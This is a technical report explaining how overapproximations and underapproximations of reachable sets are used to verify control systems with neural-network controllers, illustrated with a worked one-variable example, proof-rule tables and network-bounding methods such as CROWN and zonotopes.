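# Overapproximating and underapproximating the reachable sets of control systems with learned controllers

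## Learned controllers and the states they can reach

A control system consists of a physical process, called the plant, and a controller that observes the plant's state and sets its input. The plant may be a car, a drone or a chemical reactor, and the input a braking force, a rotor speed or a valve setting. Engineers used to derive most controllers from equations. For plants where this is difficult, they now often train a neural network, on data or in simulation, to compute the input from the plant's state. This report calls the plant and the network together a *neural feedback system*.

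A trained network works well in the situations its designers tried, but it is hard to tell from its weights what it will do in others. Reachability analysis addresses this by computing sets of states instead of single runs. If an engineer can compute every state a car could reach over the next five seconds, and none of them is a collision, then no run of the modelled system collides in that time. Research groups have built tools for this and compare them in a friendly competition every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which tested four tools on 12 benchmark problems.

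### The closed loop

In discrete time the model is a rule that leads from one state to the next. Let x be the state, a list of n numbers such as positions and speeds. At step k the network N reads the state and the plant f responds:

uₖ = N(xₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here u is the control input and w is a disturbance, an input that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a slope in the road. The analyst knows only that w lies in a given set W. The analysis assigns no probabilities to the disturbances, and a guarantee has to hold for every sequence of them that W permits. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) also includes a bounded sensor error, so that the network works from a slightly wrong reading of the state.

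Turning this model into a verification problem requires a set of initial states, a time horizon, an unsafe set and a goal set. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) collect these in a single definition, together with the region of the state space over which the certificate must hold. The avoid property holds when no trajectory enters the unsafe set within the horizon, and the reach property holds when every trajectory from the initial set enters the goal set within the horizon. Definitions of the reach property differ on timing, which matters in practice. Everett and colleagues require the system to be in the goal set at the final step, whereas Akinwande and colleagues let each initial state have its own arrival time.

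Physical plants move continuously, so many models describe the plant with a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u, w), instead of a step rule. The network still reads the state only at times 0, h, 2h and so on, where h is the control step, and its output stays constant between readings. This is called a zero-order hold. *RINO*, Goubault and Putot's paper on a tool of the same name, includes an adaptive cruise control benchmark of this kind, with six state variables, three for each of two cars. The leading car starts at a position between 90 and 91 and the following car between 10 and 11. The horizon is 5 time units and the control step is 0.1, so the network chooses an acceleration command 50 times.

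Holding the control input constant during each control interval simplifies the analysis. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) treats the input as an extra state variable whose derivative is zero. Within each interval, the analysis then requires solving only an ordinary differential equation, and the network matters when the input changes.

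### The network as a function

The networks in question are mostly feedforward: information passes through a sequence of layers from input to output, without loops inside the network. A neuron forms a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation. For a whole layer, with a matrix W of weights (not to be confused with the disturbance set) and a vector b of biases, this reads

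z_new = σ(W·z_old + b)

where the first layer takes the state as its input and the last layer usually leaves out σ. Three activations are common:

- ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero;
- sigmoid(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1;
- tanh(y) = 2/(1 + e⁻²ʸ) − 1, which has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1.

Without activation functions, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and the controller would be linear, a case control theory has handled for decades. With ReLU, the network is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, and on each region the network is a weighted sum plus a constant. It therefore maps a polyhedron (a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities) to a finite union of polyhedra. Sigmoid and tanh networks are curved, so in general a finite number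 of flat pieces can't reproduce them exactly.

The controllers in the benchmarks are small. Those that Goubault and Putot analyse include networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and others with two hidden layers of 200. After training, every weight is known, so the analyst has a complete formula for N. The problem is hard because the formula has many pieces and the loop applies it repeatedly to its own results.

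### Reachable sets and their approximations

The *forward reachable set* at a given time contains all the states in which the system can be at that time, starting from the given initial set. In discrete time it follows from a recursion. R₀ is the initial set, and

Rₖ₊₁ = { f(x, N(x), w) : x in Rₖ, w in W }.

In continuous time, where there is no next step, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) defines the reachable set at time t as the states at time t of all trajectories that start in the initial set, under all disturbance signals with values in W. The *reachable tube* over an interval [0, T] is the union of these sets over the interval. An avoid property in continuous time is a condition on the tube, because a car that is clear of an obstacle at every control step may still hit it between two steps.

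Since the exact reachable set is rarely available, tools compute an approximation instead. An *overapproximation*, or outer approximation, is guaranteed to contain the exact set, and an *underapproximation*, or inner approximation, is guaranteed to lie inside it. A method is *sound* if the containment it claims always holds for the model analysed. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the whole state space overapproximates every reachable set and the empty set underapproximates every one, but neither is useful. Methods therefore aim for sets that are both sound and close to the exact one. Whether a proof requires an overapproximation or an underapproximation depends on the claim, as discussed in the next section.

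### Why test runs are not a proof

The usual alternative is simulation, in which an engineer picks starting states and disturbances, runs the model, and looks for failures. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry widely uses simulation because it scales to large systems. If the simulation is accurate, a run that ends in the unsafe set also proves that the avoid property fails.

Runs that end well are a different matter. An initial set such as an interval of positions contains infinitely many states, and each of them can meet infinitely many disturbance sequences. Ten values for each of six state variables already give a million starting points, and they leave every state in between untried. Nor can one assume that a network behaves between two test points as it does at them. Consider, for a small positive number d, the expression

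[ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − d) + ReLU(x − a − 2d)] / d.

The spike is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2d, where it rises to 1 and falls back to zero. Three neurons are enough to produce it, and with a small enough d, it fits between any two test points.

Simulation can contribute to a proof when it is combined with a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can drift from each simulated one. Althoff and colleagues mention a family of methods that calculate such bounds and cover the reachable set with finitely many of the resulting neighbourhoods. Without the bounds, the simulations would establish nothing about neighbouring trajectories.

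### Why exact sets are out of reach in general

Restricting attention to simple plants does not remove the need for approximation. For sufficiently complicated plants, the reachability question was already known to be undecidable even with no controller, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in finite time. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that with a ReLU controller, the question is undecidable even for a trivial plant whose next state is the network's output.

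Schilling and Zimmermann use a neural network to simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal model of computation with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero, and a final line stops the machine. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will stop. Schilling and Zimmermann encode the machine's situation in three numbers, the current line p and the two counters, and build a network that maps each situation to the next.

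For every line ℓ, a small group of neurons tests whether p equals ℓ. For example, the expression ReLU(ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ)) is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 at every other whole number. A match switches on the neurons that carry out instruction ℓ, while the neurons for all other instructions copy their inputs unchanged. The last layer adds up the results and subtracts the surplus copies. Each pass through the loop is one step of the machine, so the system reaches the target set, in which p is the number of the final line, exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore decide whether any given machine stops, which no algorithm can do.

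The networks in this proof have three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the initial set is a single state. With more inputs and outputs, one hidden layer is enough. So restricting the problem to trivial plants or shallow networks does not make exact analysis possible in general.

The theorem, however, concerns whether the system will ever reach the target, with no time limit. In the construction itself, the state after any given number of steps is easy to find by running the network. Schilling and Zimmermann also identify a broad class of plants for which one can check the reachable states step by step for a whole polyhedron of initial states. The class includes plants that switch between several linear rules, which can express the dynamics of an adaptive cruise control. If the target is reachable, the procedure will eventually establish this. If it is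 not, the procedure may run forever, but a fixed horizon ends the search after finitely many checks. Undecidability also applies to a whole class of systems, and a particular system in that class can still be easy to analyse.

A finite horizon makes many such problems solvable in principle, but they remain hard. Finding out whether a ReLU network has a bad input is NP-complete even for a single pass. One can check a proposed bad input quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study how the difficulty grows when the same network is applied repeatedly, for networks with at most four neurons in any layer. The difficulty depends on how the time limit T is written. If T is written as a row of T marks, so that a longer horizon makes the problem statement longer, the question remains NP-complete. If T is written in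 binary, where 20 digits can represent a million steps, the question becomes NEXP-complete, a class whose hardest problems provably take more than polynomial time. With no time limit, the question is again undecidable.

These are worst cases, and the networks that attain them were constructed rather than trained. The construction depends on stretching, because each simulated move along a Turing machine's tape multiplies a coordinate by 4. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that systems which never push states apart avoid the two harder classes. A well-designed controller often pulls states together, so there is some reason to expect practical problems to be easier than these worst cases. For smooth activations such as tanh, however, the exact question involves exponentials, and whether any algorithm can decide it depends on contested mathematical hypotheses.

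Some groups compute exact reachable sets over a few steps. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, do so for loops in which ReLU networks with internal memory represent both plant and controller. They represent the sets as hybrid zonotopes. A zonotope is a symmetric polytope, written as a centre plus a weighted sum of vectors with each weight between −1 and 1. The hybrid version adds linear constraints and weights that can only be −1 or 1, so that one formula can describe a union of many pieces. Every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds more of these two-valued weights at each time step, and thirty of them can distinguish about a billion pieces. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user cap their number, which gives an overapproximation instead of the exact set. According to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using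 Relaxed Verification* (2025), one can write the exact problem for a ReLU controller as an optimisation problem with some integer variables, but the amount of computation required often leads people to use methods that are sound but incomplete, meaning that they never prove a false property but sometimes fail to prove a true one.

### An example with one state variable

The rest of the report uses one system small enough to work out by hand. Its state x is a single number, for instance the difference between a room's temperature and the desired one, and the plant follows the rule

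next x = x + u + w.

The controller is a network with one hidden layer of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

When x is positive the second neuron gives zero, so u = −0.5x. When x is negative the first neuron gives zero and the second gives −x, so u is again −0.5x. At x = 0 both give zero. The whole loop therefore reduces to

next x = 0.5x + w,

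and the controller halves the deviation at every step, apart from the disturbance. The initial set is the interval [1, 2]. In some calculations w is zero, and in others it can take any value in [−0.1, 0.1], possibly a different one at each step.

In the version without disturbance, a state between 1 and 2 leads to one between 0.5 and 1. Conversely, any number y between 0.5 and 1 is the successor of 2y, which lies between 1 and 2. The exact reachable set after one step is therefore [0.5, 1]. Proving this requires both facts, because the first shows only that [0.5, 1] is an overapproximation and the second shows only that it is an underapproximation.

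The interval [0.4, 1.1] is an overapproximation because it contains the exact set. It also includes states such as 1.05 that the system cannot reach in one step. The interval [0.6, 0.9] is an underapproximation because the system reaches every state in it from some start between 1.2 and 1.8. The interval [0.7, 1.2] is neither, because it omits 0.6, which the system reaches from 1.2, and includes 1.1, which the system could reach only from 2.2, outside the initial set. Its width is 0.5, the same as that of the exact set, so comparing widths would not reveal the mistake.

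## What each approximation can and cannot prove

An overapproximation contains every state the system can reach, so any property that holds for all its states holds along every trajectory. An underapproximation contains only states the system can reach, so some real trajectory leads to each of them. The proof rules below follow from these two facts alone, so they hold for both neural and hand-designed controllers.

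### Rules for forward sets

The table gives the rules for sets computed forward from the initial set. In continuous time, checking a condition "at every time" requires approximating the reachable tube.

| What the computation finds | What follows | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The overapproximation misses the unsafe set at every time up to the horizon | The avoid property holds | Every reachable state lies in the overapproximation, and none of its states is unsafe |
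| The underapproximation meets the unsafe set at some time | The avoid property fails | A real trajectory leads to each state in the underapproximation, including the unsafe one |
| The overapproximation lies inside the goal at one time | The reach property holds | At that time every trajectory is somewhere in the overapproximation, hence in the goal |
| The underapproximation meets the goal at some time | At least one trajectory arrives | A real trajectory leads to the shared state |
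| The underapproximation contains the whole goal at some time | The system can reach every state in the goal | Each goal state has a trajectory that leads to it |
| The overapproximation misses the goal at every time up to the horizon | The reach property fails, and no trajectory arrives at all | A trajectory that arrived would have to leave the overapproximation |
| The underapproximation sticks out of the goal at one time | Some trajectory is outside the goal at that time | A real trajectory leads to the part that sticks out |

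The second rule also covers ordinary testing, because an accurate simulated run gives a one-state underapproximation. Testing is not enough to apply the fifth rule, because finitely many runs cannot cover a goal that contains infinitely many states.

Swapping the two approximations turns valid inferences into similar-looking invalid ones. The most dangerous is "the underapproximation misses the unsafe set, so the system is safe". The empty set is an underapproximation of every reachable set, so this reasoning would prove every system safe. In the running example without disturbance, the exact reachable set after one step is [0.5, 1], and [0.6, 0.9] is an underapproximation. If all states from 0.95 upwards are unsafe, the underapproximation misses them, but the system still moves from 1.95 to the unsafe state 0.975.

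An overapproximation that touches the unsafe set does not prove a violation. If no trajectory gets past 1 and the unsafe states begin at 1.05, the overapproximation [0.4, 1.1] still touches them. Similarly, an overapproximation that overlaps the goal does not prove that any trajectory arrives, since the system may be unable to reach any state in the overlap. Even if the overapproximation contains the whole goal, there may be parts of the goal that no trajectory visits. An underapproximation inside the goal does not prove that every trajectory arrives, because the trajectories it leaves out may end elsewhere.

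If the overapproximation touches the unsafe set and the underapproximation misses it, no rule applies, and the avoid property may hold or fail. *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2019) therefore calls the rules semi-decision procedures, meaning that any answer they give is reliable, but they may not give one. For linear systems, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute both sets and refine them automatically until one of them proves or disproves the property. This can still fail if the exact set touches the unsafe set at a single boundary point, because every overapproximation will touch the unsafe set too, and every underapproximation may miss it.

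### Goals and arrival times

Akinwande and colleagues note that forward overapproximations are sound for reach properties as well as avoid properties. The third rule in the table thus contradicts the common shorthand that safety needs overapproximations and goals need underapproximations. That shorthand holds for sets computed backward from a target but not for forward sets.

The forward rule requires the whole reachable set to fit into the goal at one moment. This condition is sufficient for the reach property but not necessary. For example, a car might advance exactly one metre per step, start somewhere between 0 and 3 metres, and have the stretch from 10 to 11 metres as its goal. Every trajectory enters the goal, but the reachable set is always three metres long and never fits into the one-metre goal, so the rule cannot prove the property even with the exact set.

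Cutting the initial set into three pieces, each a metre long, helps in this case. The piece from 0 to 1 fits into the goal after 10 steps, the next piece after 9 and the last after 8. Together, these results prove the property for the whole initial set, even though the pieces arrive at different times.

Splitting the initial set does not help when the spread in arrival times comes from the disturbance. *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) gives an example in which a state moves down the number line at a speed that the disturbance can vary between 1 and 3, and the target is the interval [−1, 0]. Every trajectory that starts at 2 crosses the target, because it moves continuously and never stops. At full speed it leaves the target at time 1, but at the lowest speed it does not arrive until time 2, so the trajectories from this single start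 are never all in the target at the same time.

Whether such a system satisfies the reach property depends on the definition. It does if each trajectory may arrive at a different time. Akinwande and colleagues use a forward reach property in which the arrival time may depend on the initial state but not on the disturbance, so the property fails from the initial state 2. This definition is stricter but easier to check, because it only requires testing one set at a time.

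### Maximal, minimal and robust sets

Mitchell calls the forward reachable set defined in the first section the *maximal* reachable set, because the input is used to make the set as large as possible. He contrasts it with the *minimal* reachable set, which contains the states that trajectories reach whatever the input does. Write φ(t; x₀, w) for the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x₀ under the disturbance signal w. A state z then belongs to

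- the maximal set if there is a disturbance w and an initial state x₀ with φ(t; x₀, w) = z;
- the minimal set if for every disturbance w there is an initial state x₀ with φ(t; x₀, w) = z.

In the running example, let w take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. For a fixed w, one step turns the initial set [1, 2] into the interval from 0.5 + w to 1 + w. The maximal set contains the states reachable for at least one w, so it is the union of these intervals, [0.4, 1.1]. The minimal set contains the states reachable for every w, so it is their intersection, [0.6, 0.9]. The first section used the same two intervals as approximations of the reachable set without disturbance, but here both are exact.

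Goubault and Putot define a *robust* reachable set, which always contains the minimal set and lies inside the maximal set. They split the input into an uncontrolled part and a part that someone can choose, such as a controller setting. A state belongs to the robust set if, for every value of the uncontrolled part, some choice of the other part and some initial state lead to it. One of their small examples replaces the dynamics with a product a·e, where a is uncontrolled and lies between 3 and 5, and e can be chosen between 1 and 3. When a is 3, the possible products run from 3 to 9, and when a is 5, they run from 5 to 15. The robust set is therefore [5, 9], whereas the full range of the product is [3, 15].

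Each of these sets can be overapproximated or underapproximated, and what the rules in the table prove depends on which set is approximated. If an underapproximation of the maximal set meets the unsafe set, some disturbance causes a violation. If an underapproximation of the minimal set meets the unsafe set, then for every disturbance, some initial state leads to a violation. Proving safety against all disturbances requires an overapproximation of the maximal set, because an overapproximation of the minimal set may omit states reached only under some disturbances.

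### Why the order of quantifiers matters

A state belongs to the minimal reachable set if, for every disturbance, there is an initial state from which the system reaches it. This initial state may depend on the disturbance. Requiring the same initial state to work for every disturbance is a stronger condition, which can fail even when the weaker one holds.

In the running example, the target [0.7, 0.8] lies inside the minimal set [0.6, 0.9], so for every disturbance w, some initial state reaches it. For example, 1.3 leads to 0.75 when w is 0.1, and 1.7 leads to 0.75 when w is −0.1. But no single initial state reaches the target under every disturbance, because the possible successors of each state fill an interval of width 0.2 and the target is only 0.1 wide. Someone can therefore guarantee reaching the target only if they know w before choosing the initial state.

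The same difference determines what a minimal set can show about safety. So far the input has been adversarial, and for that case Mitchell proves that the exact maximal sets and tubes, forward or backward, all give the same answer about whether the system is safe. He then asks whether some input, which may be chosen based on the initial state, keeps the system safe. This question matters if the input is a steering command that a pilot has yet to give. Mitchell shows that the minimal forward set and tube give no information about whether such an input exists.

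His example is a point that moves right at speed 1, while the input sets its vertical speed anywhere between −1 and 1. If the point starts at a horizontal position between 0 and 2 and a height between −4 and 4, the minimal forward tube extends to position 6. The tube overlaps an unsafe block that occupies positions 5 to 7 and heights −2 to 2, yet the point can steer around the block from every start. If the starting heights instead run from −2 to 2 and the block's heights from −4 to 4, the minimal tube ends at position 4 and misses the block. But a point that starts at position 2 and height 0 cannot avoid this block, because it can climb or descend by at most 3 before it reaches position 5. The tube is misleading in both cases because its definition lets the initial state depend on the input, whereas a real controller chooses the input after the initial state is fixed.

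In a neural feedback system the network fixes the control input, so the remaining input is usually the disturbance, and the adversarial reading is right. The order of the quantifiers matters again when the analyst treats some parameters as adjustable. The robust sets of Goubault and Putot allow the adjustable parameters to depend on the disturbance. To find a single setting that works for every disturbance, which is a stronger requirement, they propose analysing each setting separately and taking the union of the results. This is practical only for a finite list of settings.

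Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, later extended their approach to formulas in which "for every" and "there is" alternate in any order. The extended approach covers both a controller that knows the disturbance and compensates for it and one that must succeed without knowing it. *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026) also computes inner and outer approximations for general problems of this type. It leaves conditions joined by "or" and applications such as controller design to future work.

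### A car and a cannon

Goubault and Putot try out the different sets on a car that should drive to position 1. Its controller is a formula with two gains:

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −Kp·(x − 1) − Kd·v

Here x is the position and v the velocity. The gain Kp determines how strongly the car accelerates towards its destination, and Kd how strongly it brakes as it gets faster. The car starts at a position between −0.1 and 0.1 with a velocity between 0 and 0.1. The gains are uncertain, with Kp between 1.95 and 2.05 and Kd between 2.95 and 3.05, and the analysis covers 5 seconds.

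In the overshoot test, all positions from 1 upwards count as unsafe. The overapproximation of the maximal tube contains none of these positions, so the car does not overshoot for any permitted start and gains. A second test moves the boundary to 0.95 and covers the first 4 seconds. Here the underapproximation of the maximal set overlaps the unsafe region, which proves that the car reaches that region for some start and some gains.

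The robust underapproximation shows that for every value of one gain, some initial state and some value of the other gain lead to a violation. When the gains exchange roles, the robust underapproximation does not intersect the unsafe region, so it does not settle whether the same result holds. The paper's text and figure captions disagree about which gain is which.

Their last conclusion about the car depends on the simple shape of the unsafe region. The overapproximation of the minimal tube excludes positions from 0.95 upwards, and they infer that some pair of gains keeps the car out of the region from every start. Mitchell's result shows that this inference is not valid in general, because each unsafe state might need a different pair of gains to avoid it. Here, though, the car starts below 0.95 and moves continuously, so it can enter the region only by passing through 0.95. A pair of gains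 that keeps it from that position therefore keeps it from all higher ones. The argument also requires the computed set to contain the minimal tube for the whole period. Minimal sets for separate moments would not be enough, since the suitable gains could differ from one moment to the next.

Many tasks combine a goal with an unsafe set. Goubault and Putot define a *reach-avoid* problem for forward sets, which requires only that some trajectory enter the goal while staying out of the unsafe set for the whole horizon. This is weaker than this report's reach property, which requires every trajectory to reach the goal. An overapproximation that never intersects the unsafe set and an underapproximation that intersects the goal together prove that such a trajectory exists. If the underapproximation also contains the entire goal, safe trajectories reach every point in it. Goubault and Putot call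 this the *sweep-avoid* property and see a use for it in path planning.

A cannon that fires over a wall illustrates both properties. The bullet's mass is the disturbance and lies between 11 and 15, while its velocity, angle and position at firing can vary within given ranges. The bullet hits the wall if its height is 2 or less at any time between 0.4 and 0.6. The overapproximation stays above that height throughout this interval, so no permitted shot hits the wall. One target is the band of heights from 3 to 4 between times 0.75 and 1. This band lies entirely within the robust underapproximation, which proves that for every permitted mass, and every height and time in the band, some permitted shot reaches that height at that time.

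The second target is moving, and the robust underapproximation meets it only between times 0.3 and 1.2. In that period, a hit is possible whatever the bullet's mass. The overapproximation meets the target until 1.35, so a later hit is impossible, and the time from 1.2 to 1.35 remains undecided. The shot that hits may depend on the mass, so a gunner who does not know the mass may have no single shot that works for every bullet.

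The two approximations can also concern different variables. For a quadrotor model with 14 state variables, Goubault and Putot prove that some initial states lead to a roll angle of 5 degrees within 5 seconds, and that the pitch angle never exceeds 0.15 degrees. Proving that some trajectory reaches the roll angle requires an underapproximation, while proving that no trajectory exceeds the pitch limit requires an overapproximation.

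### May-sets and must-sets

The analysis can also start from the target and work backward to the states that lead to it. With a disturbance, this gives two sets. The *may-set* contains the states from which at least one disturbance leads to the target, and the *must-set* contains those from which every disturbance does. In the notation of Akinwande and colleagues, next(x, t) is the set of all states that the system can be in t steps after x. A state x is in the may-set for t steps if next(x, t) intersects the target, and in the must-set if next(x, t) lies inside it.

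Suppose the goal in the running example is [0.5, 0.9]. After one step from x, the system is somewhere between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1. This interval intersects the goal if its upper end is at least 0.5 and its lower end is at most 0.9, so the may-set is [0.8, 2.0]. The interval fits inside the goal if its lower end is at least 0.5 and its upper end is at most 0.9, so the must-set is [1.2, 1.6].

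The initial set [1, 2] lies entirely within the may-set, so from every initial state, some disturbance leads to the goal in one step. The initial set does not lie entirely within the must-set, so reaching the goal in one step is not guaranteed. For example, a disturbance of 0.1 takes the state from 1.8 to 1.0, which is beyond the goal.

When a tool can only approximate these sets, the property determines both which set it should compute and on which side it may err.

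| What the computation finds | What follows | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Overapproximated may-sets of the unsafe set, for every number of steps up to the horizon, miss the initial set | The avoid property holds | A start from which any disturbance led to the unsafe set would lie in one of them |
| An underapproximated must-set of the goal contains the initial set | The reach property holds | From every start, every disturbance leads to the goal |
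| An underapproximated may-set of the unsafe set meets the initial set | The avoid property fails | From a shared state, some disturbance leads to the unsafe set |
| An overapproximated must-set of the goal leaves out some initial state | Arrival after that number of steps is not certain | From that state, some disturbance leads elsewhere |

The first two rules prove properties, and the last two, which use the opposite approximations, refute them. The last rule applies only to a fixed number of steps, and a start outside the must-set for each individual number of steps may still be certain to reach the target at some time. In Mitchell's example of a state that moves down at a speed between 1 and 3, the must-set for exactly t time units is [3t − 1, t], which is empty once t exceeds one half. A start at 2 belongs to none of these sets, although all its trajectories cross the target. Refuting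 a reach property that lets trajectories arrive at different times requires an overapproximation of the must-set for the whole period. In this example, that must-set is [−1, t].

The second rule also applies more widely if different initial states may arrive at different times. The initial set then only has to lie in the union of the underapproximated must-sets for different numbers of steps, not in any single one.

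Approximating the wrong set also leads to errors, even when the approximation is in the right direction. If an underapproximation of the goal's may-set contains the initial set, this proves only that each initial state can reach the goal under some disturbance. If an overapproximation of the unsafe set's must-set misses the initial set, this proves that no initial state is certain to fail, but some disturbance may still cause a collision from any of them.

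The sides are reversed between safety and goals because the must-set of the goal is what remains after removing the may-set of everything outside the goal. A state is outside the must-set exactly when some disturbance leads from it to a state outside the goal. In the example, a step can end below 0.5 from any x below 1.2, and above 0.9 from any x above 1.6, which again leaves [1.2, 1.6]. If a method overestimates the may-set being removed, it underestimates the must-set.

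Akinwande and colleagues use "outer set" for an overapproximated may-set and "inner set" for an underapproximated must-set, so the two approximate different exact sets. Whenever the disturbance matters, they would differ even with perfect computation, so a gap between them is not necessarily a sign of imprecision. In the running example, perfect computation would give an outer set of [0.8, 2.0] and an inner set of [1.2, 1.6]. From states in the outer set but not the inner set, whether the system arrives depends on the disturbance.

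The words "maximal" and "minimal" can also mislead. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) studies plants whose control input is not yet fixed. For an unsafe target, the aim is to find the states from which every control input has some disturbance that leads to the target. The paper associates this set with minimal reachability, because the control input works to keep it small. For a goal, the aim is to find the states from which some control input succeeds against every disturbance, and the paper associates this set with maximal reachability. Once a network has fixed the control input, the first set becomes the may-set and the second the must-set. But if the disturbance is the only input, the may-set is the maximal backward set in Mitchell's terms and the must-set is the minimal one, which reverses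 the pairing. Because other papers use the two words in still other ways, Wetzlinger and Althoff name their sets by the order of the quantifiers.

In principle, exact forward and backward sets answer the adversarial safety question equally well, but numerical errors affect them differently. Mitchell points out that a contracting system, which pulls neighbouring trajectories together in forward time, pushes them apart when followed backward, so errors that shrink in a forward computation grow in a backward one. In the running example, the controller halves the deviation at every step, so shrinking the goal by 0.01 at each end shrinks the must-set one step earlier by 0.02 at each end. Mitchell also gives the example of a very strongly contracting transistor circuit, where he estimates that an error could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more within a short simulation. Good controllers often make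 a system contract, which makes long backward computations unattractive.

A proof can combine forward and backward analysis and keep the backward part short. Akinwande and colleagues divide the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps. For a reach property, they check whether the forward overapproximation after F steps lies inside an underapproximated must-set of the goal for B steps. If it does, every trajectory is in the must-set after F steps and in the goal after B more. For an avoid property, the forward overapproximations up to step F must miss the unsafe set, which rules out entering it during those steps. The overapproximation at step F must also miss the overapproximated may-sets of the unsafe set for every number of steps from 0 to B, which rules out entering it during the remaining B steps.

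## How overapproximations are computed and why safety proofs use them

To compute an overapproximation of the forward reachable set, a tool goes round the control loop with sets instead of single states. It starts with the initial set and performs the same operations in every control step:

1. Compute a set U that contains the network's output for every state in the current set X.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can move to from X when the control input lies in U and the disturbance lies in W.
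3. If necessary, enclose that set in a shape the tool can work with, such as a box, and make it the current set for the next step.

If X contains every state the system can be in at one step, then U contains every control input the plant can receive at that step, so the new set contains every state the system can be in at the next step. The initial set satisfies this condition, so all later sets do too. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) proves the corresponding statement for continuous time, where the second operation produces a series of sets that each cover a short time interval. The union of these sets contains every state the system can reach up to the horizon. The proof requires only that the enclosures of the network and of the plant are sound, and tools compute these enclosures in widely varying ways.

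For discrete-time systems, the first two operations can also be merged. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to write the plant and the network as one formula for the next state, then bound each component of that formula over the current set.

### Bounding the network

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, the tool combines the lower bounds of the inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of those with negative weights. For the upper bound it does the reverse. Because ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, applying the activation to both bounds gives the neuron's output interval. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if x lies between −1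 and 1 and the network outputs the difference between two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), the output is always zero. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because each neuron has the interval [0, 1].

Linear relaxation replaces each activation with two straight lines, one below it and one above it. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and r, there is nothing to approximate if l ≥ 0, when the output is z, or if r ≤ 0, when the output is zero. If l < 0 < r, the neuron is *unstable*, and the bounds are

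a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r·(z − l)/(r − l), for any fixed a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (r, r) on the graph of the ReLU. The graph is convex, so it never rises above this line between them. The lower line is valid because a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. For an input between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. The gap between this line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it is 0.75. Narrower input ranges give smaller gaps, which is one reason small sets are easier to analyse accurately.

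To bound the whole network, a tool can work backward from the output, as in the widely used CROWN algorithm. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, the algorithm replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This leaves a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, and the algorithm repeats the replacement until only the state remains. The lower bound works the other way round. The result is a pair of linear functions with

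A₁x + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ A₂x + b₂ for every x in the current set.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use these bounds for a large class of activations and note that interval arithmetic is the special case in which all slopes are zero. In the example with two identical neurons, slopes of 0.5 narrow the output range from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5]. The slope a of the lower line can be anything between 0 and 1, and a good choice depends on the property to be proved. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe a refinement, α-CROWN, that adjusts the slopes by gradient methods. Every slope in that range is sound, so the optimiser can stop at any time and the bound still holds.

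A third approach sends a geometric set through the layers. Zonotopes suit this well, because a layer's weighted sum turns one zonotope into another without any error: the tool multiplies the centre and the vectors by the weight matrix and adds the bias to the centre. As Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) explain in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, only the activation requires an overapproximation. For an unstable ReLU, one can choose the lower line parallel to the upper one. With an input between −1 and 3, the output then lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75, or in zonotope form

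0.75z + 0.375 + 0.375e, with e between −1 and 1.

The input z is a weighted sum of the zonotope's vectors, so the output remains linked to the other neurons and to the state. Each unstable neuron adds one new vector to the zonotope.

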